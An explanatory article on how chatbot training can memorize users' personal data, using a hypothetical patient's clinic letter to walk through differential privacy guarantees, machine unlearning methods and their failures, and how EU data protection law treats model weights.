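Without the letter, the stranger can do no better than a random guess, so p is one in a million. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, the chance with the letter is at most 7.4 in a million. The limit still applies if the stranger ranks all million codes by probability, as in a test with canaries, and guesses the top one. If the website allowed a thousand guesses, p would be one in a thousand and the limit would be 0.74%.

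The guarantee is much weaker for facts that are easy to guess. A stranger who knows that Calder attends a kidney clinic might have a 20% chance of guessing her diagnosis without the model. The formula then limits the chance of a correct guess to about 148%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the chance of a wrong guess lowers the limit to about 89%, but that is still far above 20%, so it gives Calder little protection.

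### A secret in several records

Now suppose that Calder pastes the code into ten chats, and that the guarantee protects each chat separately. To compare a model trained on all ten with a model trained on none, remove the chats one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of e^ε, and these factors multiply. For k records, Vadhan's general result is

chance with the records ≤ e^(kε) · p + k · e^(kε) · δ

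The table uses the same six-digit code and an ε of 2, and leaves out δ.

| Records containing the code | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 or more | No limit |

For ten records, e²⁰ is about 485 million, so the first part of the formula comes to 485. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance that the model will reveal the code, although the model won't necessarily reveal it.

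In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) worked out the exact guarantee that private gradient descent gives to a group of records. In their examples, with δ held fixed, ε grows almost in proportion to the number of records in the group, whereas the general method made it grow exponentially. Even proportional growth would raise ε from 2 to about 20 for Calder's ten chats, which is far too high to protect a six-digit code.

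### Sequence, conversation or user

An ε therefore means little without the privacy unit, which is what the two datasets in the definition differ by. If the unit is a sequence, they differ by one fixed-length stretch of text, and a long conversation may fill several sequences, each with its own guarantee. If the unit is a training example, the protection depends heavily on how the developer prepares the data. Splitting Calder's five-message chat in the way described earlier would put her letter into six examples, which would raise the limit for her code from 7.4 in a million to 16%.

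Using the whole conversation as the unit fixes that problem, but it doesn't fix the problem of the phone number at the end of Calder's other chats. For someone with hundreds of chats, the user is the right unit. The two datasets then differ by everything Calder has ever written to the chatbot, and the limit of 7.4 in a million holds whether she mentioned the code once or 300 times. It would not hold if she had two accounts that the company counted as two people.

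*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives chatbot conversations as an example of data where one person contributes many records. In its Enron email training data, half of the senders had two emails or fewer, but the average was 13.2 and one sender had 5,049. If differential privacy is applied to each email rather than each sender, the people who sent the most get the weakest protection, although they have probably revealed the most.

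To protect users, Chua and colleagues draw each batch from users instead of examples, take a few records from each user, and average that user's gradients. They then clip the average, so all of Calder's chats together can change the batch's total by no more than C. Another approach is to cap the number of records per user and add enough noise to protect all of a user's records as a group.

### VaultGemma

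Google applied differential privacy to the whole of VaultGemma's pre-training. The model has about 1 billion weights, and Google released it in September 2025 as the largest open model trained this way. *VaultGemma* reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the privacy unit.

A sequence can contain several short documents or part of a long one. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. Each copy counts as a separate unit, and with seven copies the guarantee no longer limits the chance of revealing a six-digit code.

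Google detected no memorization when it tested about a million training samples, using a 50-token cue and a 50-token continuation for each. The result fits the theory, but a random sample consists mostly of rarely repeated text, which ordinary models also seldom reproduce.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore ran a harder test. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public training dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of about the same size without differential privacy, and 10.9% for the larger Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. In one case it completed the second half of a long, random-looking string, which it could hardly have guessed.

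These results are consistent with Google's guarantee, which protects single sequences. Diwan and colleagues couldn't see VaultGemma's own training data, so they don't know how often each passage appeared there. Their test does show that "no detectable memorization" holds for the samples Google drew but not for the model in general.

The loss of performance is large, as Google's own comparison shows.

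| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years before its release. VaultGemma may trail Gemma 3 partly because it used the older Gemma 2 design and training methods.

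The largest gap in the table is in trivia, which depends on remembering facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this loss of factual accuracy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim. For science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although it was trained before the articles on those topics existed. The software's checks are imperfect, but when people checked a different model's articles, they also found more unsupported claims after private training.

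A privately trained model can make up information it failed to learn instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, which can make false statements more likely. If asked for Calder's phone number, such a model might well invent one.

Private training also takes a lot of computing power. Noise matters less when it is averaged over more examples, so VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences each, and training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size, batch size and number of steps. With differential privacy, the best choice is usually a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise use.

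### Private training on users' data

A developer can reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by pre-training a model without it and using it only for later training on sensitive data. Researchers have applied this approach to product reviews, emails and, in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), private computer code. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment with reviews in which models trained without differential privacy reproduced planted secrets 80% of the time. Artificial reviews from the largest privately trained model were almost as useful for training other software as those from its non-private counterpart.

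The guarantee then covers only the later stage. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for companies that want to train Gemma models on their own data, and the workflow is meant to protect only that data. If Calder's letter had already been in the pre-training data, private training afterwards would not remove it.

Protecting whole users is harder than protecting single examples. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) was the first paper to do it for a language model. With an ε of 4.6, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary one, but training took roughly 60 times as much computation. The same procedure on data from 100 million users would have reduced ε to 1.2, because each person would contribute a smaller share of the data. This favours big chatbot companies, which have many more users than any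 research dataset.

That model was of an older and much smaller type than today's chatbots. Chua and colleagues measured how much differential privacy worsened the predictions of GPT-2 small, which has 125 million weights, using up to ten emails from each Enron sender. They report perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model equally unsure of the next one. Perplexity was 19.5 without differential privacy. Protecting each sender raised it to 28.5 with an ε of 8 and to 35.2 with an ε of 1.

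Capping each user's contribution reduces the noise but discards data. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, suggest setting the cap at the median number of examples per user if the software samples individual examples. The median among the Enron senders is two, so the sender with 5,049 emails would contribute only two of them. Sampling by user usually gave better results than sampling individual examples. In tests on Stack Overflow posts and news articles, training with either approach improved a model with 350 million weights compared with not training it on that data.

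In their experiments, Charles and colleagues shuffled the data and worked through it in order, as developers often do, but calculated ε as if each batch had been a fresh random draw. Shuffling can give weaker privacy than the calculated ε indicates, so they advise against quoting such figures as guarantees for real private data. Google changed VaultGemma's data loading to avoid this problem.

User-level research in 2026 still used small models. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model with 355 million weights on the Enron emails, but had only enough memory to adjust its last two layers and output stage. Choosing better public data for pre-training lowered perplexity by about 13% at an ε of 1. This gain is useful, but the experiment does not show how well user-level training would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

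### What chatbot companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe safeguards for chats, such as filtering out personal details and separating chats from accounts. These safeguards change the data before training, so they are not differential privacy, which changes the training itself. They also don't give Calder an ε that she could use to work out her risk. A company may still use differential privacy without advertising it, or may have described it in a technical document that few users would see.

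Google has published the most detail, but it trained VaultGemma on web documents, code and science articles, so the model is not evidence of how Google trains Gemini on chats. *VaultGemma* acknowledges that user-level privacy would be a better choice where data clearly belongs to particular users. To be meaningful to Calder, a promise would have to state ε, δ, the privacy unit and the stages of training it covered.

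### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy allows a model to learn what many people's data have in common. If hundreds of patients paste in letters with the hospital's switchboard number, the model may learn that number, and most people would want it to. Differential privacy also allows conclusions about groups. In Vadhan's example, a study shows that smoking is linked to lung cancer, so anyone who knows that a person smokes can infer that the person has a higher risk, even if that person wasn't in the study.

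A secret that several people share is harder to protect. Suppose Calder's sister and husband also ask the chatbot about Ruth Calder's kidney disease. Even with the user as the unit, her diagnosis is in three users' data, so with an ε of 2 the guarantee allows its probability to rise by a factor of about 400 instead of 7.4. Calder can't fix this by opting out. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) raises this objection to differential privacy for language in general, because people constantly write about each other and a secret is no less sensitive when a family or community knows it.

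The guarantee also covers only what training produces, not readable copies of the letter stored elsewhere. A thief who broke into the database, or a court that ordered the company to hand over its logs, would get the same text whatever the value of ε.

A developer can truthfully advertise differential privacy even when ε is so large that the formal limit is useless. The limit disappears at an ε of about 14 for a six-digit code and about 18 for the last eight digits of a phone number. Training with a very large ε can still prevent much of the memorization that researchers can measure.

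Ramesh and colleagues showed this by training GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without differential privacy, the model recalled facts that appeared only once in each pass. It no longer recalled those facts when trained with an ε of 1,311, a value too high for the formal limit to be meaningful. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass.

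The gap arises partly because the formal limit has to hold even against the attacker that Abadi and colleagues allow for, who has the weights, knows exactly how the training worked, and controls every other record in the dataset. A stranger typing questions into a chatbot has none of these advantages. But the low leakage in the GPT-2 experiment is weaker evidence than a proof, because Ramesh and colleagues tested five facts at each level of repetition and measured only the probability the model assigned to the right answer after one fixed wording. A more thorough search might have found traces that their test missed.

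## Unlearning and output filters after training

Suppose the company has already trained the model on Calder's letter when she asks it to delete her data. Deleting the chat log is easy. To remove the letter's effect on the weights, the company would have to find every training example that contains the letter, cancel the effect of those examples, and keep the rest of the model working. Unlearning is the name for methods that attempt this. The company could instead leave the weights alone and filter the model's output, which is much cheaper but doesn't remove anything from them.

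### The standard of success

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) requires that training on a record and then unlearning it produce the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as never training on it. This standard is stricter than differential privacy, which lets each record have a small effect on the weights.

Nobody can tell from one set of weights whether a model meets the standard, because training involves chance and runs on different data could produce the same weights. Researchers therefore compare the unlearned model's behaviour with that of a reference model trained on everything except the deleted data.

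### Retraining, in whole or in part

The surest method is to remove the letter from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. This discards the computation used to train the old model, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) say in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is often too expensive for today's largest models. A company can collect deletion requests and retrain once for all of them. Leaving deleted chats out of the training data for future models, as Anthropic promises to do, eventually has the same effect, as long as the new model doesn't start from the old one's weights or train on its outputs.

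After retraining, the copies that the company removed have no influence on the weights. Any copies it missed still do.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the amount of retraining with a method called SISA. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Within a shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice. The system combines the models' outputs by vote to produce each answer. If Calder's letter is in slice 30 of shard 7, the developer returns to the weights saved just before that slice and repeats the rest of that model's training without the letter. The other models don't need retraining because they were not trained on the letter.

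The table shows the results with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 |
| ImageNet (photos of objects) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 |

Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points. A chatbot company could try something similar by sharding only the training stage that uses chats.

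The number of requests is a bigger obstacle. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards. If 60 users with chats in random shards asked for deletion at once, the company could expect to retrain about 19 of its 20 models. Grouping the users most likely to ask into the same shards would help, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would still pass the limit quickly.

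Bogen and colleagues also point out that developers can't apply methods like SISA to a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Research on exact deletion has since moved to language models, and *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes a method for models with billions of weights.

### Approximate methods

Approximate methods adjust the existing weights and cost very little compared with retraining. They need the letter itself and usually some other text that the model should keep. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign in the training rule:

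w ← w + η · ∂L/∂w

Each step now raises the loss on the letter, so its words become less probable. The loss has no upper limit, however, and if the developer continues for too long, the model stops producing sensible text about anything. A common remedy is to keep training on other text at the same time, by minimising

−L(letter) + L(other text)

Negative preference optimization treats the letter as an answer that people have rejected. Let r be the letter's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the original ones. The method minimises

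(2/β) · ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant, often 0.1. This quantity starts at about 13.9, when r is 1, and approaches zero as the letter becomes less probable. The pressure on the weights therefore fades instead of growing without limit. Another variant trains the model to answer questions about Calder with "I do not know".

Other methods edit the weights more directly. To use a task vector, the developer trains a copy of the model on the letter until the copy has memorized it, then subtracts the resulting change in each weight from the original model. The developer can also calculate which parts of the network respond most strongly to the letter and change only those. This limits the side effects, but those parts also help the model write other letters, and Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly locate one training example in the weights.

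### How TOFU and MUSE test unlearning

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

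For each question, the test compares false answers with a reworded version of the true one:

R = average probability of the false answers / probability of the true answer

For a question about Calder, the true answer might be "Ruth Calder has early kidney disease" and a false one "Ruth Calder has asthma". A model that had memorized the letter would have a low R. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's R values with those of a model trained without the deleted authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference.

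When Maini and colleagues tried to make a model forget two authors, none of their four approximate methods passed the test for forgetting. When they tried to remove more authors, some models passed but had become unusable, with one answer about an author's career ending in "running running running".

Later methods scored much higher. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 for unlearning two authors. But the score is a p-value, so a high value shows only that the test found no difference. With two authors, the test uses just 40 questions, which makes a difference harder to detect.

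*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table gives some of the news results. In the recall columns, a higher score means the model's output is closer to the original text or the right answer. The membership column compares each model's result on a membership test with the retrained model's result, so zero is ideal. A large negative number means the deleted articles still look like training data, and a large positive number means they look much less like training data than they do in the retrained model.

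| Model | Wording of deleted articles | Facts in deleted articles | Membership | Facts in other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on other articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Negative preference optimization, kept close to the original on other articles | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
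| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

The retrained model scored 20.8 on wording it had never trained on, because parts of any news article are predictable. A score of zero is therefore a sign that the model has been damaged. Gradient ascent alone came close to the ideal membership result, but only by destroying the model's ability to answer questions about any of the articles. The task vector had almost no effect.

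Lee, Huang and colleagues also had models unlearn four sets of articles one after another, and the models generally became less useful with each round. This matters for a chatbot company because it would receive new deletion requests every day.

### Memorized text that comes back

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. The table shows how well three models reproduced the wording of the Harry Potter books on the MUSE test, with one variant of gradient ascent as the unlearning method.

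| Model | Full precision | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the books | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Trained on the books, then unlearned them | 13.0 | 75.6 |

The unlearned model appeared never to have trained on the books when its weights were stored at full precision, but it recovered most of the knowledge it was meant to lose when they were stored in 4 bits. Across the methods designed to keep a model useful, the average share of targeted knowledge that remained rose from 21% at full precision to 83% at 4 bits. Storing the weights in 8 bits made little difference compared with full precision.

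Rounding explains both results. With N bits, the software rounds each weight to a multiple of Δ:

Δ = largest weight / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 1 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.26 to 0.27. With 4 bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.125 and both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.008 and the two values stay different. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid harming the rest of the model, so rounding can erase them.

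Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried larger changes to only the most relevant parts of the network. In one case this cut the score for the books' wording at 4-bit precision from 66.0 to zero, though the model got worse at answering questions about related material. In another case, the model's score on a test of factual knowledge fell to zero.

Newer methods resist rounding better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that memorization stayed low at 4 bits on the news and book versions of MUSE. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, found that rounding to 8 or 4 bits did not consistently restore that material, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. *QUAIL* (2026) takes rounding into account during unlearning. The 2024 result therefore reflects a weakness of particular methods, not of unlearning in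 general.

An unlearning method that survives rounding may still fail under further training, which is a harder test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then tested them on other deleted facts that couldn't be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information had still been in the weights. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods on dangerous scientific knowledge and found that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. Rewording a question or putting five examples before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

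Both studies concern facts, which usually appear in many documents. A single letter leaves a much fainter trace and might be easier to remove permanently. But Deeb and Roger warn that tests may overstate how robust unlearning is when the model learned the information in a late, separate round of training, as in TOFU and MUSE. The worry for Calder is that removed information could return without anyone attacking the model, because companies routinely compress models and train them further. In the Enron experiment, reinforcement learning on harmless questions increased recall of email addresses.

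### Filters on outputs

An output filter is separate software that checks a response before the user sees it. It might compare the response with a list of blocked phone numbers, or use a second model to recognise medical details about named people. The company can add Calder's number to the list within minutes without changing the weights, so the model's other abilities stay intact.

An output filter doesn't change the weights, so any memorized data stays in them. The filter protects Ruth Calder only if every user's output passes through it, and anyone who downloads an open model can run the model without the filter. A simple filter that lists "020 7946 0018" would also miss the same number written out in words. A filter that blocked every mention of Ruth Calder would block answers about other people with that name.

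The company must keep the information that Calder asked it to delete, because the filter has to check outputs against it. Bogen and colleagues give an earlier example from Facebook, which once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could find and remove copies. Storing only a hash of Calder's phone number would hide it from a casual reader, but a thief who stole an ordinary hash could try all 100 million possibilities for the last eight digits.

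### Removal, suppression and the law

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removal and suppression. Removal means the data has no effect on the weights. Suppression means the model, or the product built around it, is less likely to output certain information. A law may require either, both or something else, so achieving one doesn't establish compliance.

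An output filter can suppress Calder's letter without removing it from the model's weights. Even removing the letter doesn't guarantee that the model won't output the information in it. A model retrained without the letter could still produce her phone number by chance. It could also infer her diagnosis from what it had learned about similar patients if a user described her age, symptoms and prescriptions.

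Whether removal or suppression is the right goal depends on the complaint. If Calder objects that the company used her letter without permission, the relevant remedy is removal, because a filter wouldn't address her objection. Suppression matters more if she fears that a stranger will learn her diagnosis. Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will improve much soon, and suggest that regulators ask whether a company made reasonable best efforts instead of expecting perfect results.

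Some of their examples, such as removing "Spiderman" from a model, are harder than Calder's case because nobody can say which images count. A chat is a definite record, so it is easier to decide what to remove. Maini and colleagues are also more hopeful about private individuals, since a model should be able to lose facts that appeared only a few times without much damage elsewhere. Neither point shows that an approximate method has removed the chat.

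Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, take up the problem of evidence. They tested eleven methods for four things: forgetting the data, preserving other knowledge, leaving no trace that an outsider could detect, and letting the company show the user that something had changed. No method managed all four. For the last, they measure the average drop in the log-probability of each token in an answer:

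G = average of [ln p(token | original model) − ln p(token | unlearned model)]

A company could show that G is large for Calder's data and close to zero for everyone else's. Where an unlearning method doesn't produce this gap, Tiwary and colleagues train the model further until it does. They then hide the gap from outsiders by having the *original* model draft each answer. If a draft's G is too high, the system discards it and tries again with the draft's content words blocked. With this addition, all eleven methods matched a retrained model on evidence and on hiding traces, and nine preserved other knowledge better than before.

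This is a clever way to control what users see, but it only suppresses output. The original weights stay in service, along with anything they memorized. The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the company can train the model to produce the score it later shows the user. A high G proves that the second model assigns the data a low probability, but either model could still contain the information.

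### The problem of targeting one chat

Every method in this section needs Calder's text, or at least a way to find it. If the company has cut the link between her chats and her account, it may not know which training examples are hers. If it has already deleted them, it has no text to use for approximate unlearning. The company would therefore have to keep the letter until unlearning was finished, even though she asked for it to be deleted.

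Unlearning a clinic letter may also require other patients' letters. Maini and colleagues found that unlearning does the most damage to closely related knowledge, and suggest that similar text is probably best for limiting this damage.

The company would then struggle to tell whether unlearning had worked. TOFU compares many answers at once, but the company would have only Calder's case to test. The earlier experiments with inserted documents showed that a text appearing once usually changes the model's predictions very little. For many single chats, the side effects of unlearning could be larger than the trace it is meant to remove.

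Unlearning that goes too far can also reveal the deleted data. A model that never trained on Ruth Calder's phone number would give each possible digit about a 10% chance. Suppose that, after unlearning, the model gives nine of the digits about 11% each and the correct one almost nothing. That unusually low probability reveals the correct digit. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Calder but will discuss anyone else gives away less, though it still suggests that she asked for something to be deleted. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists a study from the same year on detecting such traces from a model's outputs alone.

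Retraining a model from scratch without the deleted text can still expose that text if the old model survives. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared models from before and after such retraining. They assumed an attacker who knew the first half of each deleted passage and had access to both models' token probabilities. On text from the MUSE benchmark, the small model Phi-1.5 reproduced the second half exactly in 10.1% of cases before retraining and 0.4% afterwards. Using both models together raised the rate to 22.4%, because the differences between them revealed what had been removed. For the larger Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 38.4% with the old model alone to 43.8% with both.

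The number of passages removed made little difference, so grouping Calder's request with other people's might not protect her. But these models differed only in the deleted data, while a company's next model usually differs in many other ways, which would probably make the comparison less revealing. The risk is greatest for open models, since the developer can't recall versions that people have already downloaded.

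Memorized text could also survive in a second model trained on the first model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Xiong and colleagues describe evidence that biases planted in the first model can grow stronger in the second, but found no formal analysis of whether memorized text passes between them. If the first model reproduced Calder's number in the second model's training examples, unlearning the number in the first would leave the second unchanged. The company would have to trace every model trained on the first model's outputs, including any its customers had built.

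## When European law treats weights as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so suppose that Calder has moved to Dublin and kept her London number. If the weights contain data about her, then storing the model, copying it and using it to answer questions can all count as processing her data, and she has rights over that processing. Otherwise, her rights apply to the logs, the training dataset and anything the chatbot writes about her, but not to the model itself.

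### The definition and the test of reasonable means

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". This includes trivial facts and false statements. If a chatbot writes that Ruth Calder has asthma, that statement is personal data about her even if she doesn't have it.

A person can be identifiable even if nobody has named her. Companies and regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify her, by the company or anybody else, given the cost, time and technology available. If none of those means would work, the information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply. According to flib.nl's *When do anonymized and pseudonymized data qualify as personal data?*, the EU's Court of Justice explained in *Breyer* (2016) that a person is not identifiable if the law prohibits identifying her, or if doing so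 would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is negligible.

Calder's letter names her, so anyone who has the text can identify her. The difficulty is getting the text out of the weights, and the measurements described earlier vary enormously. Making 580 attempts is clearly a reasonable means, but making attempts for three billion years is not. Someone would usually also need the beginning of the letter, and the people most likely to have it, such as Calder's family or the hospital, already know the rest.

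### Whether weights can hold personal data

Denmark's data protection regulator in 2023 and Hamburg's in 2024 took the position that large language models contain no personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) summarises the argument before rejecting it. The argument is that training turns names and facts into abstract mathematical representations and probabilities, so the finished model has no record of anyone. The Danish regulator compared models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only totals and conclusions. For example, a clinic could publish the share of its patients who have kidney disease without revealing who they are.

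If that is right, a company can store, copy or sell a model without processing personal data, and a request to erase Calder's letter doesn't apply to the weights.

The comparison with statistics suits most training text, which leaves only faint traces spread over billions of weights, but not text that a model has memorized. Researchers extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A hospital's statistics would not be considered anonymous if readers could reconstruct a patient's file from them.

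Nolte and colleagues argue that whether information is personal data doesn't depend on its format. A JPEG file of an identifiable person is personal data even though nobody can see the face by reading the file's bytes. They reason that models memorize some of their training text, including personal data, and that the weights contain whatever someone can retrieve from them with reasonable effort. They conclude that the model itself is personal data, so even uploading or downloading it counts as processing.

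They also compare training to making a ZIP file, which overstates the similarity. Unpacking a ZIP file restores every letter, whereas a model's weights have room for only a tiny fraction of its training text. The rest of their argument is convincing for memorized passages, but it shows only that the weights hold someone's data, not necessarily Calder's.

Ireland's data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December, the EDPB concluded that such a model is not always anonymous, because information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights. Regulators therefore have to judge each model separately.

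Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if nobody is likely to get personal data about the people in its training data, either by extracting it from the weights or by querying the model. Data that a user obtains by accident counts too. The likelihood has to be "insignificant" for each of those people, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB doesn't put a number on "insignificant", so a developer that has calculated the chance of extracting a passage still can't tell from the Opinion whether that chance is low enough.

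Read literally, this test would prevent almost every general chatbot from counting as anonymous. When Nolte and colleagues asked GPT-J 6B, an older open model, to complete a sentence about the last name of the US president, it supplied "Trump". That output relates to a person whose data was in the training set. The EDPB doesn't itself conclude that almost every chatbot fails the test, but it says that a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to supply training data about specific people on request.

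The GDPR could therefore apply to a chatbot's weights because they contain information about presidents, but Calder's own rights depend on whether the weights contain any about her.

### What a developer has to prove

A company that calls its model anonymous must be able to show that it is. The EDPB says a regulator that can't confirm the claim from the company's documents can find that the company has breached the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted anything from the weights.

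The documents should explain how the company chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out or replaced, and which attackers it considered. They should also record who tested the model, when, how and with what results. One suggested item is the ratio of training data to the number of weights. A high ratio shows that the model can't have memorized everything, but it is weak evidence about any one letter, as the earlier estimates of capacity showed.

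The EDPB introduces privacy-preserving training techniques with the word "crucially", but differential privacy is the only one it names in its list. The techniques must be "appropriate and effective", but the Opinion doesn't specify an ε or a privacy unit. The test applies to every person in the data, so user-level protection fits it best. A model trained with only a sequence-level guarantee could still reveal a detail that Calder repeated in many chats.

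The EDPB does not include deduplication in its list of evidence for anonymity. It mentions deduplication only later, among extra safeguards that could help people exercise their rights once a model is in use. The list is not exhaustive, so a developer could still submit its deduplication results as evidence, and the experiments described earlier would support its case.

The EDPB accepts that output filters can make people less likely to obtain personal data by questioning a model, but notes that filters may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the weights from extracting it. Regulators have to consider direct access too, so a filter is weak evidence that a model anyone can download is anonymous. It is more useful evidence for a model that only a company's employees can use, for which regulators may accept less testing. Even then, the company has to consider what would happen if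 the weights leaked.

The EDPB wants regulators to look at tests for regurgitation, membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. For example, tests of ChatGPT using only ordinary prompts would have looked reassuring, but researchers extracted training data by asking it to repeat a word.

### Who can identify the person

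A conversation can be personal data even if it doesn't contain a name, and one holder may be able to identify the user when another can't. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The case was about comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed bank had sent to the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks. The SRB replaced their names with codes, which the law calls pseudonymisation, and passed comments to an outside firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had failed in its duty to inform the commenters.

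In *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that opinions relate to the people who express them, but that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that much depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

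In the passages that datenrecht.ch reproduces, the Court says that data also becomes personal when it is passed to a recipient who has means reasonably likely to identify someone. The person is then identifiable both when the first holder sends the data and when the recipient uses it.

The ruling makes little difference to Calder's letter, because her name and phone number are in it. It matters more for a chat in which she writes, without giving her name, that a kidney biopsy made her miss her niece's wedding in May. The chatbot company could identify her if it kept the link to her account. A software firm that ran the finished model probably couldn't, even if the model had memorized the whole chat. But if the chatbot company published the weights, a wedding guest could download them and would know at once who had written the chat. By the Court's reasoning, the company would have to take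 such readers into account, although the case did not involve AI models.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, whether information is personal data for an organisation would depend on whether that organisation could identify the person. Another organisation's ability to do so would not necessarily be enough. A firm running a downloaded model could then more easily argue that the GDPR didn't apply to the weights.

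The regulators EDPB and EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the new definition in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), their statement of 11 February, because it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow what counts as personal data. They also opposed letting the Commission decide later what stops being personal data after pseudonymisation. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted a definition to state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

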